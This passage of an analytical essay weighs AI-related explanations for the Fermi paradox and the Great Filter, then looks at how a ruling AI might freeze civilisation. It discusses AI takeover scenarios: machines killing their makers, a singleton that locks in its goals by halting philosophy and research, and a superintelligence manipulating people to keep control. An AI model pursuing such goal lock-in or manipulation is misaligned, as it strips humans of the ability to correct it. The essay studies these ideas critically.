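If the galaxy has only one or two civilizations, radio telescopes that look at a small patch of sky at a time would almost certainly miss them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the one-in-ten figure. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the true figure were one in ten million, a new civilisation would appear every hundred million years. Our galaxy would then nearly always be empty except for us, even if every civilisation lasted a million years, and we could explain the silence without invoking AI.

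A short lifetime also fails to explain Hanson's puzzle, which is that nobody has ever expanded visibly. It can explain only why nobody is sending radio signals now. If one civilisation arose per century, our galaxy would have produced 50 million of them in the last five billion years. For an even chance that none of them ever expanded, each one's chance of expanding would have to be about 1 in 70 million. AI would have to stop civilisations almost without exception, despite their different bodies, politics and histories. Garrett gives reasons to think AI is dangerous, but not reasons to think it would stop civilisations that consistently.

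### Why a murderous AI would not explain the silence

If AI destroyed every civilisation that built it, the sky should still not be empty, because the AI would remain. If it acquired resources, as the arguments about instrumental convergence suggest, it would spread from star to star and change them as it went. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, sets out this objection at length, starting from a parenthetical remark of Hanson's. In his 2010 post, Hanson credits the researcher Katja Grace with the same point and adds that if such AIs existed, "we'd see the paperclips out there".

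The objection applies to half of Garrett's argument. A nuclear war could destroy both the machines and their makers, but a superintelligence that released a virus would survive it, and Garrett finds it hard to imagine that it would still need its makers. He also says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and might spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence of a filter, but doesn't explain what would stop the machines from spreading.

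Lewis concludes more generally that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect an expanding AI to be the main danger, and vice versa. Suppose that a thousand civilisations within view have reached our stage, and that each had a 10% chance of building an AI that replaced it and expanded. We should then expect about a hundred expanding AIs, and the chance of seeing none would be practically zero. Since we see none, either far fewer civilisations have reached our stage or the 10% is far too high. But if we are the first, the sky would be empty even if our own risk were 10% or 90%.

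The silence is therefore evidence against AI as the explanation of the filter, but much weaker evidence against AI as a danger to us. It counts equally against a good outcome, because an AI that faithfully helped its makers settle the galaxy would be as easy to see as one that had killed them.

### How cheap expansion would be

All of this assumes that a civilisation with advanced AI could travel between the stars at a reasonable cost. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, gives rough figures for a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1% of the speed of light. Its energy of motion is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large nuclear power station produces in half a day. A real launch would need more, because no engine is perfectly efficient and the probe has to slow down when it arrives.

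At that speed, a probe takes 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within that distance, so a civilisation could send a probe to each by launching one a year for 10,000 years. Crossing the entire galaxy would take ten million years, or 0.1% of the galaxy's age. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

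Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg went further in their 2013 paper *Eternity in Six Hours*. They argued that a civilisation able to use most of its star's energy could also send probes to other galaxies. The six hours are roughly how long the Sun would take to supply the energy. They concluded that colonists from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now. This makes the silence much more puzzling, because an explanation that works only for our own galaxy is no longer enough.

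These calculations are about machines that nobody has built. Hanson lists the possibility that travel between the stars is much harder than it looks, perhaps because interstellar space is harsher than we realise. Part of the filter would then be a fact of physics, and a fairly harmless one, since people could live well without leaving the solar system.

### AI futures by what an observer would see

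AI could lead to several futures that would look different from a distance:

| Future | What a distant observer would see | What would have to be true for it to explain the silence |
|---|---|---|
| AI and its makers destroy each other | Signals for a century or two, then nothing | Almost no civilisation escapes |
| A ruler stays at home | At most some waste heat from one star | Almost every civilisation gets such a ruler, and none ever lets anyone leave |
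| Machines send out quiet probes | Nothing, except perhaps small objects near the observer | Every civilisation that expands stays quiet |
| Machines expand openly | Altered stars and infrared light from huge regions | It can't, unless the machines are very rare or too far away |

Astronomers have looked for the signs in the last row. A civilisation that captured most of its star's light would have to release that energy as heat, which would be detectable as infrared light. Ivliev cites a survey of infrared satellite data that found no obvious case of a civilisation doing this across much of its galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, reports that earlier searches for individual stars captured in this way also failed, though such a star would look much like one surrounded by natural dust.

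Garrett has since offered a more cheerful explanation, in which civilisations with advanced AI survive and we simply can't detect them. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that we can detect a technology from the time it becomes powerful enough until it has improved about a million-fold, after which something we wouldn't recognise replaces it. A million-fold improvement is about 20 doublings, so the detectable period lasts 20 times as long as each doubling:

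| Time for technology to double | Detectable period |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 500 years |
| 5 years | 100 years |
| 1 year | 20 years |

If self-improving AI brings the doubling time down to a year, a civilisation might be detectable for only 20 years and then survive undetected for millions of years. The idea has some support from Earth's own history, since within about 50 years people replaced much of their powerful broadcasting with billions of weak, directional digital transmitters, which are harder to detect from other stars.

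This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of radio signals. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of detected waste heat from stars and galaxies, because a civilisation that used a star's energy would produce heat whatever technology it had. Garrett recommends looking for waste heat from giant structures, which makes sense only if some advanced civilisations remain visible. He also mentions that old beacons might keep transmitting for thousands of years after their builders had moved on.

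Garrett's two papers give different explanations for why we have detected no radio signals from other civilisations. In the first, AI destroys civilisations within two centuries, and in the second, it helps them become too advanced for us to notice. Both explanations fit the radio evidence equally well, so we can't use it alone to decide which is right.

### Rulers that forbid colonisation

An unbounded controller might seem certain to expand, since it never has enough resources. But it also wants to stay in power, and colonies could become rivals. This conflict is central to Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, a later post in which Hanson argues that the biggest part of the filter still ahead of us is a stable world government that stops people from leaving. He describes four possible endings for Earth:

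- Colonists leave freely, and their descendants fill the galaxy with different cultures.
- A catastrophe is so bad that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
- Colonists leave, but Earth's government controls them for ever. Hanson considers this very hard to do.
- A world government becomes permanent and lets nobody go.

The first ending is dangerous for whoever rules Earth, because the colonists' descendants might come back with powers and values that nobody on Earth can predict. A ruler can avoid this by banning launches. Hanson thinks that governments are already becoming larger, more capable and more intrusive, and that this will probably continue even if human-level AI comes to dominate society. Once there was nothing left to invent, such a government wouldn't need to be flexible, because it would only have to maintain what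 it had.

This is a change from 1998, when Hanson thought that biology most likely explained nearly all of the filter and criticised other writers for assuming that advanced civilisations would lose interest in expansion. Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes one such argument, by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman. They expected a society of immortals to control its population strictly, avoid spaceflight because it is more dangerous than staying at home, and over time develop "a profound commitment to stasis". Hanson replied that if individuals still varied, the few who wanted to expand would eventually outnumber the rest. Only global control over reproduction could prevent this, and that would take a strong world government. He later argued that such a government could arise.

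A reader of the later post objected that the ban would have to last half a billion years, since people could leave as soon as it ended. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a government would need an annual risk of collapse of about 1 in 720 million. No human government comes close to this, but the AI institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe might be that stable, so Hanson's filter is much more plausible with AGI than without it.

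Even so, such rulers could hardly account for the whole filter. If 99% of all civilisations ended up with one, that would account for two of the 20 factors of ten, and if all but one in a million did, it would account for six. To account for all 20, practically every civilisation in the universe would have to fall under a ruler that never failed to stop a launch.

### AI that declines to expand, or expands quietly

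A ruler might also stay home because it sees no point in leaving. Ivliev describes a 2026 article by the astronomer Sergey Popov, who expects civilisations to hand more and more of their big decisions to AI as they become too complex for anyone else to manage. If people want to colonise the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI may drop the project.

Ivliev objects that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge has a good reason to keep copies in other solar systems, in case something destroys the first one. He expresses this as a condition:

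pV > c

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value of its survival, and c is the cost of sending out backups. If p is 1% and c is a billionth of V, the backups are worth ten million times their cost.

The condition leaves out the danger that worries Hanson's ruler, which is that a colony might attack or replace the civilisation that sent it. If r is the chance of this, the condition becomes pV > c + rV, and backups stop being worthwhile when r is greater than p, however small c is. Ivliev proposes strict limits on how the probes copy themselves, with regular checks and rules for switching them off. But an order to switch off takes a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away. A ruler that cared most about its own position might well decide against launching probes, while one that cared only about preserving knowledge might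 not mind what its colonies became.

Ivliev's better argument is that different civilisations would have different goals, and one is enough to fill a region with probes. If a hundred civilisations each had a 95% chance of never sending any, the chance that all of them held back would be about 0.6%.

He expects those that expand to do so quietly, with small machines that hibernate for long periods, use little energy and leave living planets alone. We could easily have missed a few of them. Ellery, an engineer who studies machines that copy themselves, thinks it would be difficult to tell whether a probe had once mined an asteroid. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which a probe's nuclear reactors might have left behind.

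Civilisations might also be quiet because they are hiding from more advanced ones that could destroy them, an idea called the Dark Forest hypothesis. Naudé (2022) points out in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that humanity would then face a threat from alien AI as well as from its own, although he regards both the singularity and existential risk from AI as science fiction for now. Hiding still doesn't explain why nobody has quietly occupied the solar system, which would have given the hiders more resources and denied those resources to potential enemies.

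Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation for the silent sky is that no old civilisation near us ever reached the stage at which machines can run and extend an industry in space by themselves. He argues that we might overlook civilisations that did reach this stage because they expand quietly, but he still places the main filter before it.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilisations die out because they have too few children. Machines would do more and more of the work but remain tools, and they would stop once their owners were gone. Dougan also suggests that machines will never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. This doesn't follow, because a machine could build copies of itself and send them to other stars without being conscious, as bacteria spread without (as far as anyone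 knows) having any experiences. The argument also assumes that other civilisations have existed. If none has, the absence of their machines is no evidence about whether machines can become conscious.

### Expanding machines that have not reached us

Open expansion could still be fairly common in the universe as a whole. In 2021, Hanson and colleagues published a model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast, visibly change whatever they take over, and stop only when they meet each other. These civilisations may be machines, and the model doesn't depend on what they want.

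The model begins with the fact that humans seem to have arrived early. The universe is only 13.8 billion years old, and many stars will shine for trillions of years. If a civilisation needs a long series of lucky steps to arise, most should appear much later than ours, when there has been more time for those steps to happen. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival, because they will have taken most of the available space long before that later time, so other civilisations have to arise early.

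They would also be hard to see in advance. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light. Its light reaches us after one billion years and its ships after two billion, so we could watch it coming for a billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, we would have about 110 million years, and at 99%, only about ten million. A young civilisation that still wonders where everyone is must be looking before the ships arrive, because afterwards it would either be gone or no longer need to wonder.

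Hanson and colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations appear about once per million galaxies and expand at roughly half the speed of light. By their estimate, these civilisations already fill about half the universe, and our descendants would meet one in about a billion years. Expanding AIs could therefore exist in large numbers without any being visible from here, so part of the visibility objection fails.

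There is still a great filter, because if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, one grabby civilisation per million galaxies is one per 10¹⁷ stars. The model also gives little indication of how many civilisations fail quietly for each one that expands, the figure that would tell us most about our own prospects. Ivliev adds that the estimates assume expansion is easy to see, and if it is usually hard to see, the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence about what is out there.

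### When honest uncertainty removes the puzzle

The silent sky is surprising only to people who expected other civilizations, and Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that few people had good reasons to expect them. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying together a best guess for each term of the Drake equation, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (Xu and Shulman, 2021), the uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude.

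The average number of civilisations we expect can be high even when the galaxy is probably empty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life starts easily, in which case our galaxy has 1,000 other civilisations, and a 90% chance that it almost never starts, in which case there are none. The average is 100, so anyone who knew only the average would find an empty galaxy astonishing, even though the chance of one was 90%.

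Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore think we are quite likely alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. That is a plausible explanation for the silence that doesn't involve AI, so the silence gives us much less reason to believe in a filter ahead, though this doesn't prove that the future is safe.

### One update with numbers

The size of the effect depends on what one believed before looking at the sky. The following numbers are only illustrations. Suppose that there are two possibilities for civilisations:

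- *Rare.* Nobody else within view has ever reached our stage.
- *Common.* About a thousand others have.

There are also two possibilities for what advanced AI leads to:

- *Open.* Most civilisations that build it expand openly, with or without their original inhabitants.
- *Silent.* None ever expands openly, because they all destroy themselves, stay at home or remain quiet.

Before looking, we give 50% to *rare* and 60% to *open*, and treat the two questions as independent. If civilisations are rare or silent, the sky is certain to look empty. If they are common and open, there is still a 1% chance that it looks empty, because the expansion might have started too recently for us to see it. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of an empty sky, and then dividing by the total of 0.703, gives these results:

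| Combination | Before | Chance of an empty sky | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and open | 30% | 100% | 0.300 | 43% |
| Rare and silent | 20% | 100% | 0.200 | 28% |
| Common and open | 30% | 1% | 0.003 | 0.4% |
| Common and silent | 20% | 100% | 0.200 | 28% |

The probability of a silent future rises from 40% to 57%, and that of civilisations being rare rises from 50% to 71%. If a third of the *open* cases were AIs that had killed their makers, the probability of that outcome would fall from 20% to 14%, a real reduction but not a very reassuring one.

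The result depends mostly on how rare we thought civilisations were:

| Starting probability that civilisations are rare | Probability of a silent future after the update |
|---|---|
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 43% |

In this model, observing a silent sky can multiply the probability of a silent future by at most 1/p, where p is the starting probability that civilisations are rare. The probability of a silent future can therefore at most double if p is 50%, and rise by at most a ninth of its earlier value if p is 90%. This is what the argument by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord means in practice.

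A starting probability of 40% for *silent* is also generous. If 99% of a thousand civilisations stayed silent, about ten would still expand, so *silent* has to mean that none expand. If we start that at only 4%, the silent sky raises it to about 8%.

### Grace's argument

Some philosophers would also apply the self-indication assumption, which changes the answer completely. It holds that our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like us exist. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) applied this assumption to the great filter and concluded that most of the filter lies ahead.

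Overcoming Bias' *Very Bad News*, another of Hanson's posts, repeats her example. Imagine three equally likely worlds with three planets each, in which only one planet gets past the filter:

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach our stage |
|---|---|
| Before life | 1 |
| Before intelligence | 1 |
| Before space colonisation | 3 |

Across the three worlds, five planets reach our stage, and three of them are in the world where the filter is still to come. If we are equally likely to be on any of the five, the chance that the filter lies ahead is 3/5 instead of 1/3. The effect is far larger with the real numbers in the update above, where the *common* cases contain about a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage as the *rare* ones. If we multiply the weights of the *common* cases by a thousand, the probability of a silent future rises from 57% to 98%.

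Hanson took this seriously enough to drastically increase his estimate of existential risk. Together with the visibility objection, it would also change which risks matter most, because an AI that expands openly couldn't be the future filter. The remaining candidates in *Beware Future Filters* were dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a totalitarian regime that ends growth. Hanson recommended building refuges, but noted that they would give little protection against such a regime.

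There are good reasons to doubt the argument. In his best-known objection to the self-indication assumption, Bostrom imagines physicists with two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to find out which is true. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under the assumption the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely, but most people would run the experiment anyway.

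Xu and Shulman quote a similar case from Olson and Ord, in which you hear two equally convincing lectures. One implies that civilisations can expand at no more than 10% of the speed of light, and the other that they can reach 90%. Slower expansion leaves room for about 729 (9³) times as many young civilisations like ours. The self-indication assumption therefore makes you about 99.9% sure that the 10% limit is right, even though you have no new evidence about spacecraft.

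Xu and Shulman also argue that the assumption doesn't lead to doom even if we accept it. A civilisation that filled a galaxy could run computer simulations of its own past, containing far more people than young civilisations ever did. If we count all observers who seem to be in our position, the assumption favours worlds where civilisations expand and run such simulations. We would then probably live in one, and would have no particular reason to expect a filter ahead for civilisations outside it. A comment under *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports the same result from a numerical model. I suspect few people who reject the conclusion that we are doomed will accept the stranger one that we live in a simulation. *SIA won't doom you* raises the more practical objection that Grace's example ignores time, although we know roughly how old our galaxy is.

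Grace's conclusion holds under some changes of method. Her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010), compares three popular principles for reasoning about one's own place in the universe. Two of them reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction, while the third gives different answers for some settings. But philosophers don't agree that any of the three is right, and a conclusion that changes from 57% to 98% depending on the principle is a poor basis for decisions about AI.

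Ordinary discoveries would be easier to interpret. If a spacecraft found life on Mars that clearly began independently of life on Earth, the start of life could hardly be the main part of the filter. Someone who had put the probability that civilisations are rare at 90% might lower it to 50%, which would raise the probability of a silent future from 43% to 57% in the update above. Radio signals from a nearby civilisation at about our own stage would be worse news, because they would show that every step up to that stage is fairly easy.

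## How a secure and pleasant world could stop developing

A ruler that never let anyone leave Earth could still treat people well. It might end war, poverty and disease, and people might live long and happy lives. It might also stop all research and refuse to let anyone change its rules, and the world would then stay much the same for as long as the ruler lasted. Some people would consider this a disaster comparable to extinction, even if nobody living there complained.

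### Bostrom's classes of catastrophe

Bostrom gave this view a framework in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In his sense, an existential catastrophe either ends intelligent life from Earth too early or permanently destroys most of its potential. He sorts catastrophes by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning something close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve:

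- *Extinction.* Humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation.* Humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- *Flawed realisation.* Humanity reaches maturity, but in a terrible way that nobody can put right.
- *Subsequent ruination.* Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

If the ruler banned research while most possible technologies were still uninvented, the result would be permanent stagnation, even if everyone was happy. If the ruler invented everything worth inventing before banning research, the world would count as a catastrophe only if something else was badly wrong with it.

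In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which no being is conscious, so nobody benefits from any of it. He calls it a "Disneyland with no children". Such a society might invent things faster than any other, so continued growth doesn't guarantee a good future. The flaw would also be hard to detect, because machines without experiences might behave just like machines that have them.

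### The surest way to keep a goal

A ruler might stop development in order to protect its own goals, since an AI that goes on learning may change its mind. *AGI and Lock-in* describes increasingly drastic ways to prevent this:

1. *Avoid certain arguments.* Weaker AI systems could learn to recognise arguments that cause doubt and keep them away from the others.
2. *Halt philosophy.* The institution could forbid all reasoning that might plausibly change its values. Even values that contradict each other could then last, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice.
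3. *Halt technology and social change as well.* The institution would then never face a situation that its founders hadn't considered, and its AI systems would have little left to learn.

Finnveden and colleagues present the complete halt as an extreme. An institution could first try milder precautions, such as frequent resets. But these all leave some chance of drift, so a ruler that cared only about keeping its goals would have a reason to choose a complete halt.

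They also raise the possibility that everyone who thinks about ethics for long enough ends up with similar values, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. If so, only an institution that refused to think about some questions could keep different values forever. Rulers with the most mistaken values would then have the most to fear from philosophy. A ruler with good values would lose little by allowing free inquiry, but might ban it anyway because the outcome couldn't be known in advance.

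### Deutsch's static societies

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that most human societies have prevented change in a similar way, though nobody planned it. Deutsch (2023), in *The Evolution of Culture*, an essay he wrote in 1994, starts from the biologist Richard Dawkins's concept of a meme, an idea that affects people's behaviour and passes from one person to another. People alter ideas as they think about them, so an idea can survive many generations unchanged only if something keeps people from altering it. Deutsch describes two ways this can happen:

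- *Rational memes* survive because people examine them and keep finding them true and useful.
- *Anti-rational memes* survive by damaging people's ability to criticise them.

A static society, in which customs and technology barely change within a lifetime, depends mostly on anti-rational memes. It suppresses dissent mainly in childhood, when adults force children to conform until they can hardly imagine doing anything else. It usually also has an inquisition or a secret police, but Deutsch considers these a "mopping-up operation" for the few people who still dissent.

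Deutsch argues that people in such a society hardly ever had ideas for improving things. His main reason is that the ideas would have spread. If somebody had thought of a slightly easier way to grow food, they would have told their friends, who would have told others, and after a few generations of such improvements the society would have been unrecognisable, which didn't happen. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) applies the same reasoning to prehistory, when people who could think creatively went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress.

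There are less sinister explanations. Small, scattered groups have fewer inventors and can easily lose an invention when the people who know it die. Deutsch accepts that population matters but thinks it has never been the biggest factor. His example is ancient Athens, which was far more inventive than the much larger rest of the world. People may also have had good ideas but been afraid to try them, since a farmer whose experiment failed might starve. Kevin Jon Fernlund, quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*, argues that conservatism was not irrational before science, because nobody could test whether a new idea was true or useful.

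Deutsch would probably deny that a static society could be pleasant. Its members suffer from hunger, disease and grief, and they can't solve these problems because that takes creativity, which threatens the society. This argument is convincing for past societies, but a ruling AI could solve most of these problems before it stopped change, which no static society in history could do. People would then have much less reason to want new ideas, and the AI might not need to frighten children to keep them from having any.

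He also calls an open society "the only stable kind of society", because people whose creativity has been forced into one channel cope badly with unforeseen difficulties. By his own account, though, static societies lasted for thousands of centuries, while the open society of the modern West has lasted only a few. Static societies eventually fell to outside forces, but a ruler with no rivals would face only natural ones, and could prepare for the ones it knew about. Deutsch's warning applies to dangers nobody has thought of, which a ruler that had banned inquiry would struggle to understand.

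### Whether stopping one thing stops the rest

Values, knowledge, technology and culture can all stagnate, but not necessarily together. The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan fixed the social order, restricted foreign contact and almost eliminated guns, yet culture flourished under their rule. Kabuki theatre, haiku and woodblock prints developed in this period, and the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants, a basic tool of algebra, at about the same time as Leibniz did in Europe. Rulers can evidently freeze politics and some technologies without freezing art or mathematics, at least for two and a half centuries.

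Other combinations are possible too:

- *Fixed values, growing knowledge.* A ruler whose only aim was to cure disease would need more and more biology. Finnveden and colleagues think that technological progress alone isn't very likely to make an institution's values drift.
- *Finished technology, growing knowledge and culture.* Even if engineers had invented every useful machine, mathematicians could go on proving theorems for ever, and composers could go on writing music. The rules of chess have barely changed in five centuries, but the way people play has changed enormously.
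- *Halted knowledge, growing technology.* Engineers could combine known principles in new ways for a while, but sooner or later they would run out of useful combinations.

Deutsch's account suggests that these separations are hard to maintain. In his example, a society knows that a certain fruit is poisonous. People may then feed the fruit to their enemies, discover that a small dose is pleasant, or find a medical use for it. Each discovery changes the society a little and may lead to others. A ruler that wanted to keep its people's way of life exactly the same would therefore have to restrict even knowledge that looks harmless.

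The two views are compatible if we distinguish the ruler's values from those of its subjects. New technology might transform what people want without changing an AI's goals. Agriculture, for example, probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. How much a society stagnated would therefore depend largely on what its ruler wanted to preserve. A ruler that only wanted to preserve its own goals could let its subjects change a great deal, unless those goals included preserving a particular religion or way of life.

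### Ashby's law

Another reason for a ruler to want a less varied world comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety concerns anything that tries to hold a condition steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

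V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses the regulator can make, and K is the variety the system absorbs without any response, as thick walls smooth out changes in the weather. V(E) is the variety left over in the outcome. If we measure variety in doublings, 64 possible disturbances count as 6 and 8 possible responses count as 3. If K is 1, the remaining variety is at least 2, which means at least four outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator would need 32 responses, or the number of disturbances would have to fall to 16.

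*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to analyse how people could keep or lose control of the things they care about. Extending this analysis to a ruling AI is an inference. People who invent and argue create disturbances, which the ruler could handle by learning more responses or by making people more predictable. If making people predictable were easier, the ruler would have a reason to discourage novelty even if it was not hostile to anyone.

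The inference is rather weak. The law concerns only disturbances that affect what the ruler wants to hold steady, so a ruler that only wanted to prevent nuclear war could ignore new styles of painting. Making people more alike also wouldn't reduce the variety of natural dangers. Principia Cybernetica Web draws the opposite lesson from the law, that a system should have as much internal variety as possible because the disturbances it may face are unlimited.

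The law is also weaker than people often claim. A regulator can need fewer responses than there are disturbances because of K, which a popular version of the law ignores. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment just by turning its random movements up or down. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's principle a limited tautology, not a general law. It is best treated as a list of the options open to a ruler, not a prediction of which one the ruler would choose.

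### Security against progress

People might ask a ruler to restrict research. Bostrom has argued that some future technology could be so destructive and so easy to use that it would devastate civilisation by default, and that preventing this might require much stronger states and worldwide surveillance. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes this idea as a challenge to people who value political liberty and technological progress and think that liberty leads to progress. Even if nearly every invention makes life better, a small chance of a catastrophic one could outweigh the benefits.

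Suppose free research has a 1% chance per century of producing an invention that destroys civilisation. Civilisation's chance of surviving a thousand centuries would then be about 1 in 23,000. If a ruler stopped research and only natural risks remained, which Toby Ord estimates at 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would be about 90%. A ruler that cared only about survival would therefore want to stop research at some point.

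It wouldn't necessarily want to stop immediately. If ten more centuries of research could remove the natural risk altogether, these would be the chances of surviving for a million years:

| Policy | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|
| Stop research now | 37% |
| Do research for ten centuries, then stop | 90% |
| Never stop | practically zero |

These numbers are invented, and the bottom row depends on research never getting safer. But they illustrate why security and progress conflict less at first than later. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the related point that an institution which halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. The most secure ruler would probably develop technology a long way before stopping.

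### Whether finished technology is a failure

A civilisation that stops inventing because nothing useful remains to invent has arguably succeeded rather than stagnated. Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation also excludes this case, since it covers only civilisations that never reach maturity.

It is hard to know when science is complete. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that most of the great principles of physics were firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year, and quantum theory and relativity followed by 1905. A superintelligence would be a better judge than Michelson, but a ruler that feared change would have a motive to declare science complete too early. If it then closed the laboratories, nobody could show that it was wrong. If science really were complete, the ruler could leave the laboratories open at little risk, because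 they wouldn't find anything dangerous.

### Diversity within limits

A single ruler also need not impose a single way of life. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a huge variety of people with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. It need not have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and lack of imagination. A superintelligence might even encourage diversity because it found diversity useful. Bostrom also suggested that a good singleton might maintain many different societies, so that if one stagnated, the others could provide ideas and a model for reform.

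He thought a singleton could also prevent some kinds of decline that might happen without one. Independent powers might waste resources on arms races or a race to colonise space, and competition might reward beings that gave up everything people value in order to work harder.

All this makes stagnation less likely under a tolerant ruler, but internal diversity can't correct a mistake in the limits the ruler sets. If every society may choose its own music, laws and religion, but none may question how the ruler treats conscious machines, then any mistake in that treatment will persist in all of them. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals. By that definition, people under a benign ruler could control almost everything in their daily lives but not the most important decisions.

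As a remedy, Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that can be changed only by a few approved means, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could prevent coups and still let people alter its goals. But somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as real reflection, and a superintelligence that was good at persuasion could lead people to whatever conclusion it preferred. The remedy therefore requires a ruler that won't manipulate people, even when it can't persuade them fairly.

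### Living well without being needed

Even if knowledge kept growing, people might contribute nothing to it. Bostrom takes up this problem in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He told Index.vn, in *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*, that the book "begins from the assumption that everything goes extremely well". He therefore explores what a good life would be like in such a world and does not predict that it will arrive.

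The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* explains how Bostrom's book distinguishes a post-scarcity world, where people have everything they need, from a "post-instrumental" world, where no human effort is useful because machines do everything better. Bostrom thinks AI might become better than people even at looking after children, which many expect to remain a human task.

The Economist gives examples of people who already live without much necessary work. Aristocrats and bohemians enjoy the arts, monks and nuns live contemplative lives, athletes devote themselves to sport, and retired people do a bit of everything. John Maynard Keynes, however, thought nobody could look forward to an age of leisure "without a dread", because people had been trained for too long "to strive and not to enjoy". He also found the example set by the rich of his time depressing.

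None of these groups has lived in a post-instrumental world. A retired grandmother may be the person her family most relies on, and a monk may believe that his prayers save souls. Their lives show that people can do without paid work, but not that they can do without being useful. Sport is better evidence. Chess players still devote their lives to the game decades after a computer beat the world champion, because they want to play well themselves and don't care that a machine could find better moves.

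Discovery may be different, because it can usually happen only once. Some people object even to superhuman AI that does exactly what its users want, because they think it would put invention and scientific discovery permanently out of human reach. They want people to be the ones who cure diseases and prove theorems. A student can still enjoy working out a proof that a machine found years ago, but can no longer be the first to find it. On this view, the "last invention" Good described would bring a great loss even if everything afterwards went well.

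Most people never make an important discovery, so losing the chance to make one would directly affect only a few. It might also affect many others who take pride in what humanity has achieved or like to think that their children could add to it. But someone dying of a disease would hardly want to wait an extra ten years so that a human could find the cure. One suggested compromise is to build extremely capable AI with no aims of its own. People would still choose the direction of research, but the AI would make most of the discoveries.

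### How far a pleasant world could fall short

A world can seem wonderful to everyone in it and still miss most of what was possible. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter more than making survival more likely. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the series, argues that we should expect those futures to fall short.

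They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and science continues to advance. But they list flaws that this world might still have. People might own conscious digital minds, which could far outnumber the humans. They might also fill the world with blissful machines that have no friendships or freedom, which would be a terrible waste if friendship and freedom matter in themselves. If only pleasure matters, it would be a waste not to build such machines.

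The inhabitants might not notice any of these flaws. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that it often wasn't obvious even to the victims that these things were wrong. If a ruler had frozen moral opinion in 1700, slavery might have been permanent. Future people could also redesign their desires so that they were perfectly satisfied with a mediocre world. Their contentment would therefore be poor evidence that moral inquiry can safely stop.

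To show how much a single flaw could matter, the essay multiplies several factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If four factors score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, the average is 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. If all five scores are random and independent, the average product is about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand futures reaches about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures would score at least half that.

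The assumption that the five factors are independent matters a great deal. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make good decisions about other things too. At the opposite extreme, where all five always have the same score, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best one in a thousand. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures with negative value. A world full of suffering could be worse than an empty one, and it might stay that way under a ruler nobody could remove.

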